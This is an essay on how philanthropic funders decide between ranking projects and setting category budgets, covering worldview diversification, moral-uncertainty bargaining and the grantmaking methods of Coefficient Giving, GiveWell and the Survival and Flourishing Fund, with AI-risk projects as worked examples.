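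Such a limit works much like a category budget, and someone still has to decide what counts as one doubtful number. But it applies to B's benefits in S1 as well as A's, and it doesn't restrict spending when the estimates are solid.

Robust methods use a range of estimates instead of a single one. A funder who wants the best result in the worst case would choose B, C and D, which achieve at least 49 basis points anywhere between 4% and 16%. A funder who wants to minimise *regret*, the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, would stay with B, A and E. That set falls short by at most 8 basis points, while B, C and D could fall short by 49. Neither rule uses a risk category, but they recommend different grants, so a funder who wants a robust method still has to choose between them.

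Duffy tested a related approach, *ambiguity aversion*, which gives extra weight to the less favourable estimates of what a project would do. Two of her hypothetical projects reduce risk by 7.2 and 6.9 basis points per billion dollars on average. The first has a 90% chance of having some effect and, if it does, a 90% chance that the effect is good. For the second, these chances are 20% and 55%. At the higher level of aversion she tested, the first project is still valuable, but the second is worse than doing nothing. The second also ranks below a dependable project that achieves only 1.6 basis points, so an ambiguity-averse funder could pass up a project with more than four times the expected risk reduction of the one they choose.

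A funder can also check which grants depend on the uncertainty. *Portfolio decision analysis* (Liesiö, Salo and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods for choosing sets of projects, and one useful approach is to find the best set for every value in the range. In the example, B is among the best three projects for any S1 between 4% and 16%, so the funder can pay for it straight away. A is among them if S1 is above 4.8%. The last $10 million should go to E if S1 is above about 6.7% and otherwise to D or C, so any further research on S1 should aim to find out whether it is above or below 6.7%.

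## Can a single ranking hedge between worldviews?

People with the same evidence can rank projects differently because they disagree about what matters, such as how much the distant future counts. Their rankings depend on their *worldviews*, which are sets of moral, empirical and methodological assumptions. Some funders who find several worldviews plausible practise *worldview diversification*, dividing their money among those worldviews instead of backing only the one that looks best.

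### Three reasons to spread money

Funders have at least three reasons to spread their money: diminishing returns, dislike of risk, and values that can't be compared on a common scale. Only the last is a real problem for a single ranking.

Diminishing returns are already part of marginal value. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. It imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others, an even split does 14 units, while putting the whole budget into the best one does only 10.

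That is a good argument against giving one worldview the whole budget, but it doesn't support even shares. If ten times the money always does twice the good, marginal values are equal when the best worldview gets ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53% of the budget. This allocation produces 15.7 units in total, and a marginal ranking would lead to it without any special rule for worldviews.

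A funder who dislikes risk can build that into the objective, for example by scoring each set of projects by the average square root of the harm prevented. A 50% chance of preventing 40 basis points would then count the same as preventing 10 for certain, whereas a risk-neutral funder would count it the same as preventing 20. This still produces a single ranking, but of whole portfolios, because a project's riskiness depends on what else the funder has paid for. Altruists may not need this adjustment. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement on the subject, points out that a philanthropist has no equivalent of going bankrupt and so can take bigger risks than an investor.

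Neither method helps when two worldviews measure good in different units. Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on improving either 1,000 years of human life or 1 million years of hens' lives. On a human-centred worldview, a hen-year is worth 0.001% of a human-year. On an animal-inclusive worldview, it is worth 1%. The funder finds the two worldviews equally plausible, so it averages their scores. (The figures are invented, but Open Philanthropy discussed this problem in 2018.)

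| Unit | Project | Human-centred score | Animal-inclusive score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-years | Help people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Human-years | Help hens | 10 | 10,000 | 5,005 |
| Hen-years | Help people | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,050,000 |
| Hen-years | Help hens | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Helping hens comes out ahead by five to one when value is measured in human-years, but helping people comes out ahead by fifty to one when it is measured in hen-years. In each case, the worldview with the larger numbers almost entirely determines the result. With human-years, the funder would help hens as long as it gave the animal-inclusive worldview at least about a 10% chance of being right, while with hen-years it would help people as long as it gave the human-centred worldview at least about a 1% chance.

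If the funder measures value in human-years, it assumes that a year of human life is worth the same on both worldviews. If it uses hen-years, it assumes this about a year of a hen's life instead. The funder needs one of these assumptions to take an average, and it can't choose between them using evidence about hens. Severity weights have the same limitation, because they put AI takeover and dictatorship on one scale only for someone who has already decided what the scale measures.

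### Coefficient Giving's approach

Coefficient Giving currently uses four worldviews to guide its grants and its advice to donors:

- Global Health and Wellbeing gives priority to evidence and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk focuses on unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and Technological Progress emphasises improvements in discovery and innovation that build on each other.
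- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals.

Coefficient Giving generally divides money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one, without converting their results into a shared unit. It accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". Its main reason is that the worldviews may be *incommensurable*, meaning no common scale exists for comparing them. It calls this position controversial and doesn't claim it is obviously correct.

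It also gives practical reasons. An organisation that already works in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if its views change, and lessons from one field sometimes help in another. But it applies the approach to large sums spread across cause areas, and says smaller donors and people with a firm conviction can sensibly concentrate on one area.

Coefficient Giving's list of worldviews has changed. In 2016 it committed itself to "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible", without a fixed list or a rule for dividing resources among them. It also argued from fairness that people with different values, not yet knowing which of them will become rich, might agree that whoever does will put some money into the others' favourite causes. If returns diminish as steeply as the organisation guessed, the rich person would give up about half of what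 they could have achieved, and the others would gain much more than the rich person lost.

By 2018 the organisation had three main worldviews, based on two questions: whether to give great weight to the long-term future, and whether to give substantial weight to animals. The answers make four combinations, but the organisation merged the two focused on the long-term future, because people with that focus tend to support the same projects whatever they think about animals. It expected long-term work to get at least half of the money.

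In 2018, the organisation planned to give scientific research at least $50 million a year for practical reasons, such as attracting good advisers, and it planned the same for policy work. It also wanted about 10% to go to "straightforward charity", which anyone could recognise as a serious attempt to help people in need. Scientific research was not a worldview then, but scientific progress has since become one, with its own account of how to do good.

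Under the 2018 plan, a worldview's share depended on its credibility, how much was at stake according to that worldview, and whether it had unusually good opportunities. Suppose a funder mostly helps hens because it estimates that this does 2,500 times as much good as its usual health grants. It then finds a health grant that does 1,000 times as much good as usual. A single ranking would still reject that grant, but Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for making it.

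That intuition is hard to justify if the comparison between people and hens is right, because the funder would be choosing to do less good. It makes more sense if the funder doesn't trust the comparison.

### A trade that helps on every worldview

Nuño Sempere thinks dividing money this way wastes some of it. Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) describes a funder that gives each cause a fixed sum every year. Opportunities change from year to year but the sums don't, so the funder's choices imply inconsistent exchange rates between causes.

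In a hypothetical year 1, another $1 million would prevent 2 basis points of catastrophic risk or buy 10,000 years of healthy life. In year 2, it would prevent 1 basis point or buy 15,000 years. The funder moves $1 million from health to catastrophe prevention in year 1 and moves $1 million back in year 2.

| Change | Basis points prevented | Years of healthy life |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: $1 million from health to catastrophe prevention | +2 | −10,000 |
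| Year 2: $1 million from catastrophe prevention to health | −1 | +15,000 |
| Both years | +1 | +5,000 |

The funder spends the same amount overall and does better at both goals, which economists call a *Pareto improvement*. A funder that leaves the money in health in year 1 acts as if a basis point were worth at most 5,000 years of healthy life. If it also leaves the money in catastrophe prevention in year 2, it acts as if a basis point were worth at least 15,000 years, so no single exchange rate can justify both choices.

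This objection works even if the worldviews are incommensurable, because it doesn't require comparing a basis point with a year of life. It does require the funder to predict next year's opportunities and to know how much the last million achieves in each cause. Sempere admits that people can't yet make these estimates. He thinks such estimates are fairly advanced in global health, at an early stage for animal welfare, and "very rudimentary" for speculative work on the long-term future. He recommends paying for better ones, which he thinks would cost a large foundation less than $10 million.

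One commenter on the essay correctly replied that the flaw comes from fixed annual budgets, since a funder with only one worldview would have the same problem. In the example, the health programme could save $1 million from year 1 and spend it in year 2, for a gain of 5,000 years. The catastrophe programme could borrow $1 million from its year 2 budget, for a gain of 1 basis point. These are the same gains, and no money moves between worldviews.

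But loans can also be dangerous. The commenter imagined people who worry about AI risk becoming more alarmed each year and borrowing increasing amounts from a farm animal budget, promising to repay when they calm down. The farm animal budget exists partly in case the worries about AI are wrong, so lending to the AI programme because of those worries would defeat that purpose.

Such losses can also arise without fixed budgets. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who gives two moral theories equal credence and knows that a new argument will soon favour one of them. Suppose the argument will raise the person's credence in that theory to 60%. The person will then choose between a one-sided option, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both.

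If they always follow the more plausible theory, they take the one-sided option whichever way the argument goes. Before they hear the argument, the expected value of this policy under each theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 from always choosing the compromise. Splitting money 60–40 between the one-sided option and the compromise would raise this only to 3.64, if value is proportional to spending. Gustafsson argues that any method that avoids comparing value across theories will have this problem, unless it lets present choices depend on options that are no longer available.

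### Worldviews as separate agents

The same commenter questioned whether a funder needs consistent exchange rates. If worldview diversification is a way to combine the preferences of several agents, the resulting choices need not be consistent with maximising a single function. For example, a family that takes turns choosing holidays may never have decided how many days at the beach are worth a day in the mountains.

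But separate agents can trade, and sensible agents would make the trade in the table. Open Philanthropy considered such deals in 2018. For example, long-term work could get extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be above some level, and work for people alive today could get extra if the risk was below another level.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops this idea into a full method. (Plant also wrote the argument about ranking problems and solutions.) Each moral theory has an imagined representative, who owns a share of the money equal to the credence given to the theory and can spend it alone or make deals with the other representatives.

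In one of their cases, a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming pills do five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which soup kitchens do five times as much. If someone puts both theories on the same scale and averages them, giving *d*% of the money to deworming is worth

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This is highest when all the money goes to deworming. The representatives have nothing to trade, so they split the money 60–40.

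In another case, half the donor's credence is in a theory that favours more births and half in one that favours fewer. If the representatives act alone, one pays for fertility treatment, the other pays for contraception, and the effects cancel out. A funder could waste money in the same way by paying for both a centralised AI project and a campaign against it. Both theories also see some value in malaria nets, though each thinks its own favourite is better. Let f, c and m be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The method picks the shares that maximise the product of the two theories' gains over what would happen without a deal:

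(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m)

Without a deal, f and c are both one half and each bracket is zero. If all the money goes to nets, each bracket is 3 and the product is 9, its maximum. The donor should therefore pay only for nets, which neither representative would have bought alone.

This formula is the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It avoids the problem with people and hens because multiplying one theory's numbers by ten multiplies the whole product by ten, which leaves the best choice unchanged.

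The result depends on what happens if the representatives fail to agree. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, picking one theory at random to decide everything, and giving each theory its worst result. A representative whose theory would lose little from a breakdown is in a stronger position and can get more of what that theory favours. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the proportional split as the fallback, so their method returns to it when there is no deal to make.

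The outcome also depends on whether the representatives bargain over each decision separately or over many at once. In the health example, they can reach a deal only by bargaining over both years together, because each year's transfer helps one side and hurts the other.

Sempere also objects that the exchange rates produced by bargaining depend on things like the two sides' negotiating positions rather than on what the funder cares about. He calls these rates "dangling" and thinks a funder might do better to ask directly how much it values each outcome.

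He and the commenter are each partly right. When money is finely divisible, a funder that has made every worthwhile trade will behave as if it had an exchange rate, at least for small changes. But bargaining can produce that rate, so the funder doesn't have to decide in advance how many hens are worth one person. Whether that is better depends on whether the funder has a view about hens and people that it could discover by thinking harder. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a method that puts the theories on a common scale, but the later version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the choice between that method and bargaining as "an open question".

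### Do worldview shares bring carving back?

Giving each worldview its own budget requires deciding how many worldviews there are. In 2018 Open Philanthropy merged four combinations of answers into three worldviews. With equal shares, long-term work would have received half the money under the four combinations but a third under the three worldviews. The organisation never proposed equal shares, but the partition-dependence experiments suggest that people might drift towards them.

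Philosophers have the same problem with moral theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe Sophie, who gives 60% credence to utilitarianism and 40% to a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. If she follows the theory she thinks most likely, she kills the one. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30%. The other theory is now the most likely, so she must let the ten die, even though both versions of utilitarianism still favour killing the one.

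Gustafsson and Torpman proposed in 2014 that two theories count as versions of the same one only if you are certain you will never face a choice where they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply that under this rule nobody will have much credence in any theory. They imagine someone with 98% credence in giving priority to the worse off, spread over 98 slightly different versions, and 2% in utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is then the favourite theory, and it overrides the other 98 even though they all recommend the opposite.

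Gustafsson replies that anyone who finds this absurd must think the 98 versions belong together, and so must have a non-arbitrary way to group theories that a follower of the favourite theory could also use. A funder relying on this reply would still have to say what that grouping is.

Shares in proportion to credence avoid Sophie's problem. Two identical representatives with 30% of the money each will do what one with 60% would have done. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining has the same property when each theory's gain *g* is raised to the power of its credence, because

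g⁰·³ × g⁰·³ = g⁰·⁶

Splitting a worldview into identical copies therefore changes nothing, but people usually split worldviews because the parts differ. Suppose a funder divides $30 million among worldviews in proportion to its credence in each, and has 60% credence in a worldview focused on the long-term future. That 60% consists of 35% in a version that favours alignment research and 25% in a version that favours checks on government use of AI. If the funder treats these as one worldview and follows the more credible version, alignment research gets $18 million. If it treats them as two, alignment research gets $10.5 million and checks on government use get $7.5 million.

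Some methods are also sensitive to how people count projects. One proposal puts theories on a common scale by rescaling each theory's values until the available options vary equally in value under every theory. Gustafsson points out in a footnote that adding a duplicate of one option can change that variation, and therefore which option is chosen. An applicant could thus change how the method compares value across worldviews by submitting the same project twice.

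Another option is to change the list of worldviews. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, Richard Chappell (2024) argues that a worldview concerned only with people alive today lacks a good philosophical basis. He would replace the three worldviews of 2018 with pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and long shots with high potential impact. He puts global health in the second group because healthy people go on to do useful things. Care for dying people would compete with animal welfare as a way to reduce suffering, and measures to raise the birth rate might compete with global health.

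Chappell thought this would be "conservative in practice". A commenter disagreed, arguing that a funder who wanted to build human capacity would choose people by their future ability to contribute, and should probably stop helping those in extreme poverty. Chappell replied that helping poor people is so much cheaper that it may still be the best way to build capacity. Another commenter wanted a separate group for saving human lives, since many people value that for its own sake. Even a funder who always divided money by credence would give different amounts to projects depending on which version of the list they used.

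Worldview shares therefore bring back some of the carving problem. It is smaller than with risk categories if the funder separates two groups only when they really want different things. Similarly, Chappell says he would add a fourth group only if a deeper principle were at stake. But that test still leaves room for argument, as his commenters showed.

### Different values or different probabilities?

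Misalignment, misuse and power concentration are categories of risk, not worldviews. Two people can agree that all four catastrophes in the five-project example are equally bad and still disagree about how likely each one is. Because they judge badness on the same scale, the funder can average their estimates.

Suppose one adviser puts the probability of S1, an unintended AI takeover, at 4% and another puts it at 16%. The funder trusts them equally, so it uses the average, 10%. If each project removes the same share of S1 as before, A (alignment research) is worth 27 basis points, B (information security) 26, and E (the second alignment project) 22.5. D (checks on government use of AI) stays at 15 and C (misuse safeguards) at 14. The funder spends its $30 million on A, B and E, which together prevent 75.5 basis points.

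If the funder instead treated the advisers as separate worldviews and gave each $15 million, the first would fund B and half of D, and the second A and half of E. If half the funding produces half the benefit, this would prevent 71.75 basis points. By the funder's own estimate, that is 3.75 fewer than the single ranking would prevent, and the split protects no values that the average leaves out. The split does better if S1 is really 4%, so a funder who dislikes risk might still choose it, but because of risk rather than incommensurable values.

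The boundary is not always this clear. Chappell thinks the questions behind his worldviews are largely empirical, such as how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value. But Open Philanthropy recognized in 2018 that such doubts are hard to average. Someone who shares Holden Karnofsky's distrust of long calculations may reject speculative work on the long-term future. If the funder includes that person's view in the calculation with a 90% probability, the speculative work will probably still win. This isn't a fair way to weigh an objection to using the calculation. Doubts about method may therefore justify separate shares of the budget even when everyone has the same values, though a disagreement about the probability of a coup doesn't.

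### One ranking inside each worldview

A funder could divide its money between worldviews and then use a single marginal ranking within each, with no budgets for types of AI risk. A test of this approach uses two worldviews with different severity weights. In the future-focused worldview, S3 (an AI-assisted pandemic) has a weight of 0.2 and the other three catastrophes each have a weight of 1. In the present-focused worldview, S3 has a weight of 1, S1 has a weight of 0.3, and S2 (an open seizure of power) and S4 (a takeover by a secretly loyal AI) each have a weight of 0.1.

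| Project | Future-focused score | Present-focused score |
|---|---|---|
| A: alignment research | 22 | 6.2 |
| B: information security | 20 | 8.5 |
| C: misuse safeguards | 2.8 | 14 |
| D: checks on government use of AI | 15 | 1.5 |
| E: a second alignment project | 18 | 5.4 |

The columns have different units, so comparing the 22 with the 14 would be meaningless. The funder pays for A, B and C whether the future-focused ranking gets $20 million and the present-focused one $10 million, or the reverse, because B is second on both lists. It would choose E instead of C only if it gave the future-focused ranking all or nearly all of the money. Relabelling the risks makes no difference within either ranking.

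The compromise can still miss good projects that both worldviews value. Suppose the funder has only $20 million, so each ranking gets $10 million and the funder chooses A and C. Together they score 24.8 on the future-focused scale and 20.2 on the present-focused one. A new $20 million project would score 30 and 22, which is better on both scales. The funder would not choose it from either ranking, because it costs more than $10 million and each ranking includes a project that does more per dollar. To find it, the funder would have to compare whole portfolios after making the separate rankings, and switch to any portfolio that scored higher on both scales.

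Many funders of AI safety won't need separate rankings. Coefficient Giving divides its whole portfolio between worldviews, and AI risk presumably falls mostly within one of them, Global Catastrophic Risk. Donors to a fund that works only on AI may already be giving it the share they set aside for one worldview. If the fund's staff disagree about how bad a human dictatorship would be, they can first run the ranking with each person's weights. They may find, as in the five-project example, that most of the staff would choose the same grants.

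## What do budgets offer that a ranking lacks, and how do funders combine them?

Category budgets also have practical uses that don't depend on worldviews. If a foundation announces in January that it will spend $10 million on power concentration, outsiders can add up its grants in December and see whether it did. Donors who care about that risk know where to give. The foundation can hire a specialist, and people thinking of entering the field can expect funding. Someone also becomes responsible for the category, including projects nobody has started yet.

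It is easier to check how much the foundation spent, though, than whether it put each grant in the right category. Project B (information security) helps against an open seizure of power, so the foundation could file it under power concentration and say it had kept its promise, even though more of B's benefit comes from preventing an unintended AI takeover.

### What outsiders can check

Without category budgets, outsiders have to work out the split themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amount it recommends for each organisation, but its 2025 announcement didn't divide the total by type of risk. A forum user sorted 89 organisations by hand for *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), after looking at their websites. AI got between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, and biosecurity between $2.3 million and $2.9 million. The figures are ranges because some organisations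 work on two causes. A donor still couldn't tell how much of the AI money went to misalignment and how much to power concentration.

A published budget is a useful check only if the funder keeps to it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every round from late 2022 to 2024 went over its estimate, as did the 2025 round. Applicants benefited, but nobody could have used those estimates to hold the fund to a total.

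Budgets also make fundraising easier. GiveWell tells donors that it would spend extra money on opportunities at or above its funding bar, but it can't say in advance which ones. It admits that this is less compelling than a vivid story about one programme. A category budget lets a fundraiser be more specific, but it can mislead donors. If someone gives $1 million for work on coups and the funder then moves $1 million of its own money out of that category, the gift has the same effect as an unrestricted one.

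Funders can publish rankings too. GiveWell publishes its cost-effectiveness models online with a tool that lets readers change the value placed on different outcomes. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation of how the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 and then $990,000. Other donors can use this list to decide where to give, and it contains more information than a budget would.

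A ranking's inputs are harder to audit than a budget. Suppose a staff member wants to fund Project D (checks on government use of AI), which scores 15 basis points, three fewer than Project E (the second alignment project). If they estimate D's effect on the risk from secretly loyal AI at 7 basis points instead of 3, D moves ahead of E, and no outsider could show that 7 is wrong. A director could also favour D by giving power concentration a bigger budget, but everyone would see that choice, whereas a revised estimate looks like a technical matter.

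Honest revisions can have large effects too. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that it had changed how it converts GiveWell's units into its own, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. The new conversion may well be more accurate, but a 44% increase would lift E (18) above B (24) on the five-project list.

GiveWell faced a similar choice when it revised its benchmark. It used to rate programmes as multiples of a cash transfer programme run by the charity GiveDirectly, until new research suggested that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as GiveWell had thought. GiveWell then redefined the benchmark to keep its value about the same. If it had kept GiveDirectly's programme as the benchmark, a programme rated at 8 times the benchmark would have dropped to between 2 and 2.7 times. The ranking would have stayed the same, but the figures would have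 looked much less impressive to donors.

A funder can make this kind of adjustment harder to abuse by fixing its severity weights and scenario probabilities before it sees any applications, and by publishing each later revision with the grants it changed. That wouldn't stop staff from overestimating a project's effects, which they can judge only after reading the application.

### Projects that nobody has proposed

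A ranking can't fund projects that nobody has proposed. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, discusses this limit in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He describes the organisation's usual approach as "marginalist", meaning that staff think hard about how to equalise marginal returns within cause areas, and sometimes across them.

Berger sees it as an important virtue of this approach that funders should fund any opportunity that clears the bar, whatever strategy it follows. That keeps staff open to grantees, who often know more about their own field. It also guards against what he calls the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

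But Berger also writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar for funding. Staff had to recruit a founder or in effect set up the organisation themselves before there was anything to fund, so comparing applications more carefully wouldn't have produced these grants. He wants program staff to take responsibility for whole problems, even though this leaves less time for finding the best use of the next dollar.

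One person he praises for this is Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the estimates of extinction risk from biological weapons and now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work. Snyder-Beattie's plan has four parts: protective equipment, safer buildings, detectors that can pick up unknown pathogens, and rapid medical countermeasures. Someone responsible for the whole problem can see that one part is missing and look for people to work on it, while an evaluator who scores applications one at a time may not notice the gap.

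Projects funded by early grants can also grow much larger. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

This is encouraging but selective evidence. Berger picked the successes, and the letter doesn't say how many similar bets came to nothing. (He discloses that his wife works at MATS.)

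Ownership doesn't strictly require a category budget, because a marginal ranking can include the search for new projects. If a search has a probability *q* of leading to a project with value *v* and cost *c*, and the funding bar is λ, then

value of the search = q × (v − λc)

Suppose a grantmaker who spends a year searching has a 30% chance of producing a $10 million organisation that prevents 40 basis points of harm, and the bar is 1.6 basis points per million dollars. The $10 million would otherwise have gone to something at the bar and prevented 16 basis points, so the search is worth 0.3 × (40 − 16) = 7.2 basis points. The funder can compare this with what the grantmaker would achieve by reading applications instead.

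Nobody knows *q* or *v* for an organisation that doesn't exist, so a funder that demands good evidence will tend to undervalue searching. A manager with protected time and a little money can start searching without that evidence.

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger says the team saw that more capable AI systems were making empirical safety research easier, and that the main bottlenecks were now funding and talent rather than a lack of good research ideas. The team published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process to move faster.

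This is stronger evidence for having a specialist team than for having a category budget. The specialists noticed the opportunity, but they could act on it only because their spending could more than triple in a year. The figures also measure spending, and it's too early to know how much risk the grants reduced.

Teams can search within a category and still judge what they find by a common standard. Coefficient Giving's effective giving and careers team, which uses a return-on-investment threshold, ran its first call for effective giving proposals in 2025. *Going Bigger* reports that the team received about 40 applications and recommended 11 grants. The call let staff compare opportunities side by side and brought in organisations they wouldn't otherwise have seen. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

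### Coefficient Giving's bar

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains the common unit that the organization uses to compare funds. One unit, written $CG, is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Giving $1 to someone who earns $500 a year is worth 100 times as much, and a year of healthy life is worth about $CG 100,000. Staff divide a grant's value in these units by its cost in dollars.

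In one simplified example, a team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner helps only if regulators validate it, use it in countries with a serious lead problem, and then reduce the lead in paint. Staff estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. They expect the project to cut the world's lead burden by 0.16%, or about 23,000 years of healthy life. That is worth $CG 2.3 billion, roughly 6,500 times the cost.

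The bar at the time was about 2,000, so the scanner passed easily. A grant with a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return would also pass, because it has the same expected value as a nearly certain 3,000-fold return. If one fund has too few grants above the bar and another has too many, Coefficient Giving can move money between them until the last dollar does about the same good in each.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing to about 1,000. A grant can now pass if it buys a year of healthy life for $100, instead of $50. Coefficient Giving had decided to give much more, including $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, up from $175 million. It warned that the future funding it was counting on might not arrive.

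Coefficient Giving acknowledges that such estimates can rest on thin data, overlook harms and overvalue whatever is easy to measure. Its staff also consider expert advice and the quality of a grantee's leadership, and they may skip the full calculation for grants that are very small or hard to model.

The main limit for AI risk is that the unit measures health and income, and the methods are most developed for global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving says similar principles guide its other work, but this bar can't be used to decide whether the next million dollars should go to malaria or to preventing a coup. Berger writes in his letter that the organisation still faces "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

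### GiveWell's moving bar

GiveWell compares the benefit of every programme with that of giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. In November 2025, it set its funding bar at 8 times this benchmark (GiveWell, 2025). In December, it wrote that it had no current plans for further changes, but by May 2026 the bar was 6 times the benchmark (GiveWell, 2026).

The bar fell because GiveWell expected to have more money to spend. GiveWell tries to set the bar where it can fully fund everything it finds above that level (GiveWell, 2026). It committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to grant more than $1 billion in 2026. A programme worth 7 times the benchmark was therefore too weak to fund in November but good enough by May, although the programme itself had not changed. A shadow price should fall when the budget grows, but this makes planning difficult for any charity near the bar.

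GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough". Its process is mainly for judging whether a programme clears the bar, and only secondarily for ranking those that do. When two estimates are close, GiveWell relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record. This method is less demanding than a full ranking, and probably more suitable for AI risk, where estimates are even less reliable.

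A strict bar could still exclude young organisations. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) describes two small grants that GiveWell made in 2018 and 2019 to Fortify Health, which helps Indian mills add iron and vitamins to flour. GiveWell didn't yet know whether the programme could grow enough to reach the bar. By 2021 it thought this was likely and made a further grant, which turned out to be far more cost-effective than estimated. The early grants make sense if a funder counts the chance of finding a much better opportunity later.

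### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a different method, the S-Process (S is for "simulation"), in which evaluators never have to agree on a common unit. It works roughly like this:

1. The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, agrees on a set of four to twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders.
2. Evaluators draw a marginal utility curve for each application they assess. In earlier rounds they set the value of the first dollar, the point where more money stops being useful, and the shape of the curve between them.
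3. The evaluators discuss their disagreements in a series of meetings and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each evaluator.
5. The software hands out the money in small steps. Each step goes to the evaluator Tallinn most wants to defer to at that point, and then to the application that evaluator values most, given what it has already received.
6. Tallinn makes the final decision.

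For example, suppose an evaluator values the first dollar at 10 for an alignment lab and at 6 for a project that monitors government use of AI. The values fall steadily to zero at $1 million for the lab and at $600,000 for the monitoring project. If the evaluator has $800,000 to direct, the lab gets $600,000 and the monitoring project gets $200,000, because another dollar is then worth 4 in either place. But if another evaluator has already given the lab $400,000, this evaluator splits the $800,000 equally, which doubles the monitoring project's grant to $400,000.

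Only the ratios between an evaluator's own numbers matter, so one evaluator's 10 doesn't have to mean the same as another's. One enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get an organisation funded. The fund says it designed the system to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone likes.

That helps unusual ideas, but it weakens the protection against projects that lower one risk and raise another. Project H, which would help centralise AI development, could get money from an evaluator who cares mostly about misalignment. The other evaluators could argue against it in the meetings or publicly disown the recommendation. Evaluators publicly disowned the recommendations of two organisations in 2025, but both stayed on the list. To balance the enthusiasts, the fund also gives some money to a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's, and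 which directed $3.58 million in 2025.

### Why the fund added tracks

The S-Process doesn't need risk categories, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund added its Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024. The fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) argues that people on the left or the right tend to champion certain values, which makes those values hard to represent through a bipartisan consensus, even when everyone would benefit from them. The fund therefore wanted strong supporters of each value to apply, and evaluators who shared that value to read their applications.

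This fits the S-Process, in which a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, so who is on the panel matters a great deal. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), all $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab came from Fairness Track evaluators, and all $639,000 for MATS came from Main Track evaluators. Without the Fairness Track, the Brown lab might have received nothing.

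These amounts are in millions of dollars and exclude the simulated evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also added theme rounds in 2026.

| Track or round | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 |
| Freedom | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 |
| Fairness | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 |
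| Climate change | – | – | – | – | 2–4 |
| Animal welfare | – | – | – | – | 2–4 |
| Human self-enhancement | – | – | – | – | 2–4 |

The Freedom estimate for 2026 is the same as for 2025, even though Freedom evaluators had just directed more than three times the estimate's upper figure.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a track's label is a poor guide to what its evaluators fund. Freedom track evaluators recommended $1.56 million of the $1.61 million recommended in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. The fund noted that evaluators had crossed track boundaries "substantially", which made the distinctions less meaningful.

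Applicants' own labels were no more informative, since applicants could flag an application for freedom, fairness or both and had little reason not to choose both. Applications flagged for both received $10.71 million, compared with $3.6 million for fairness alone and $1.11 million for freedom alone. The remaining $18.91 million went to applications with neither flag.

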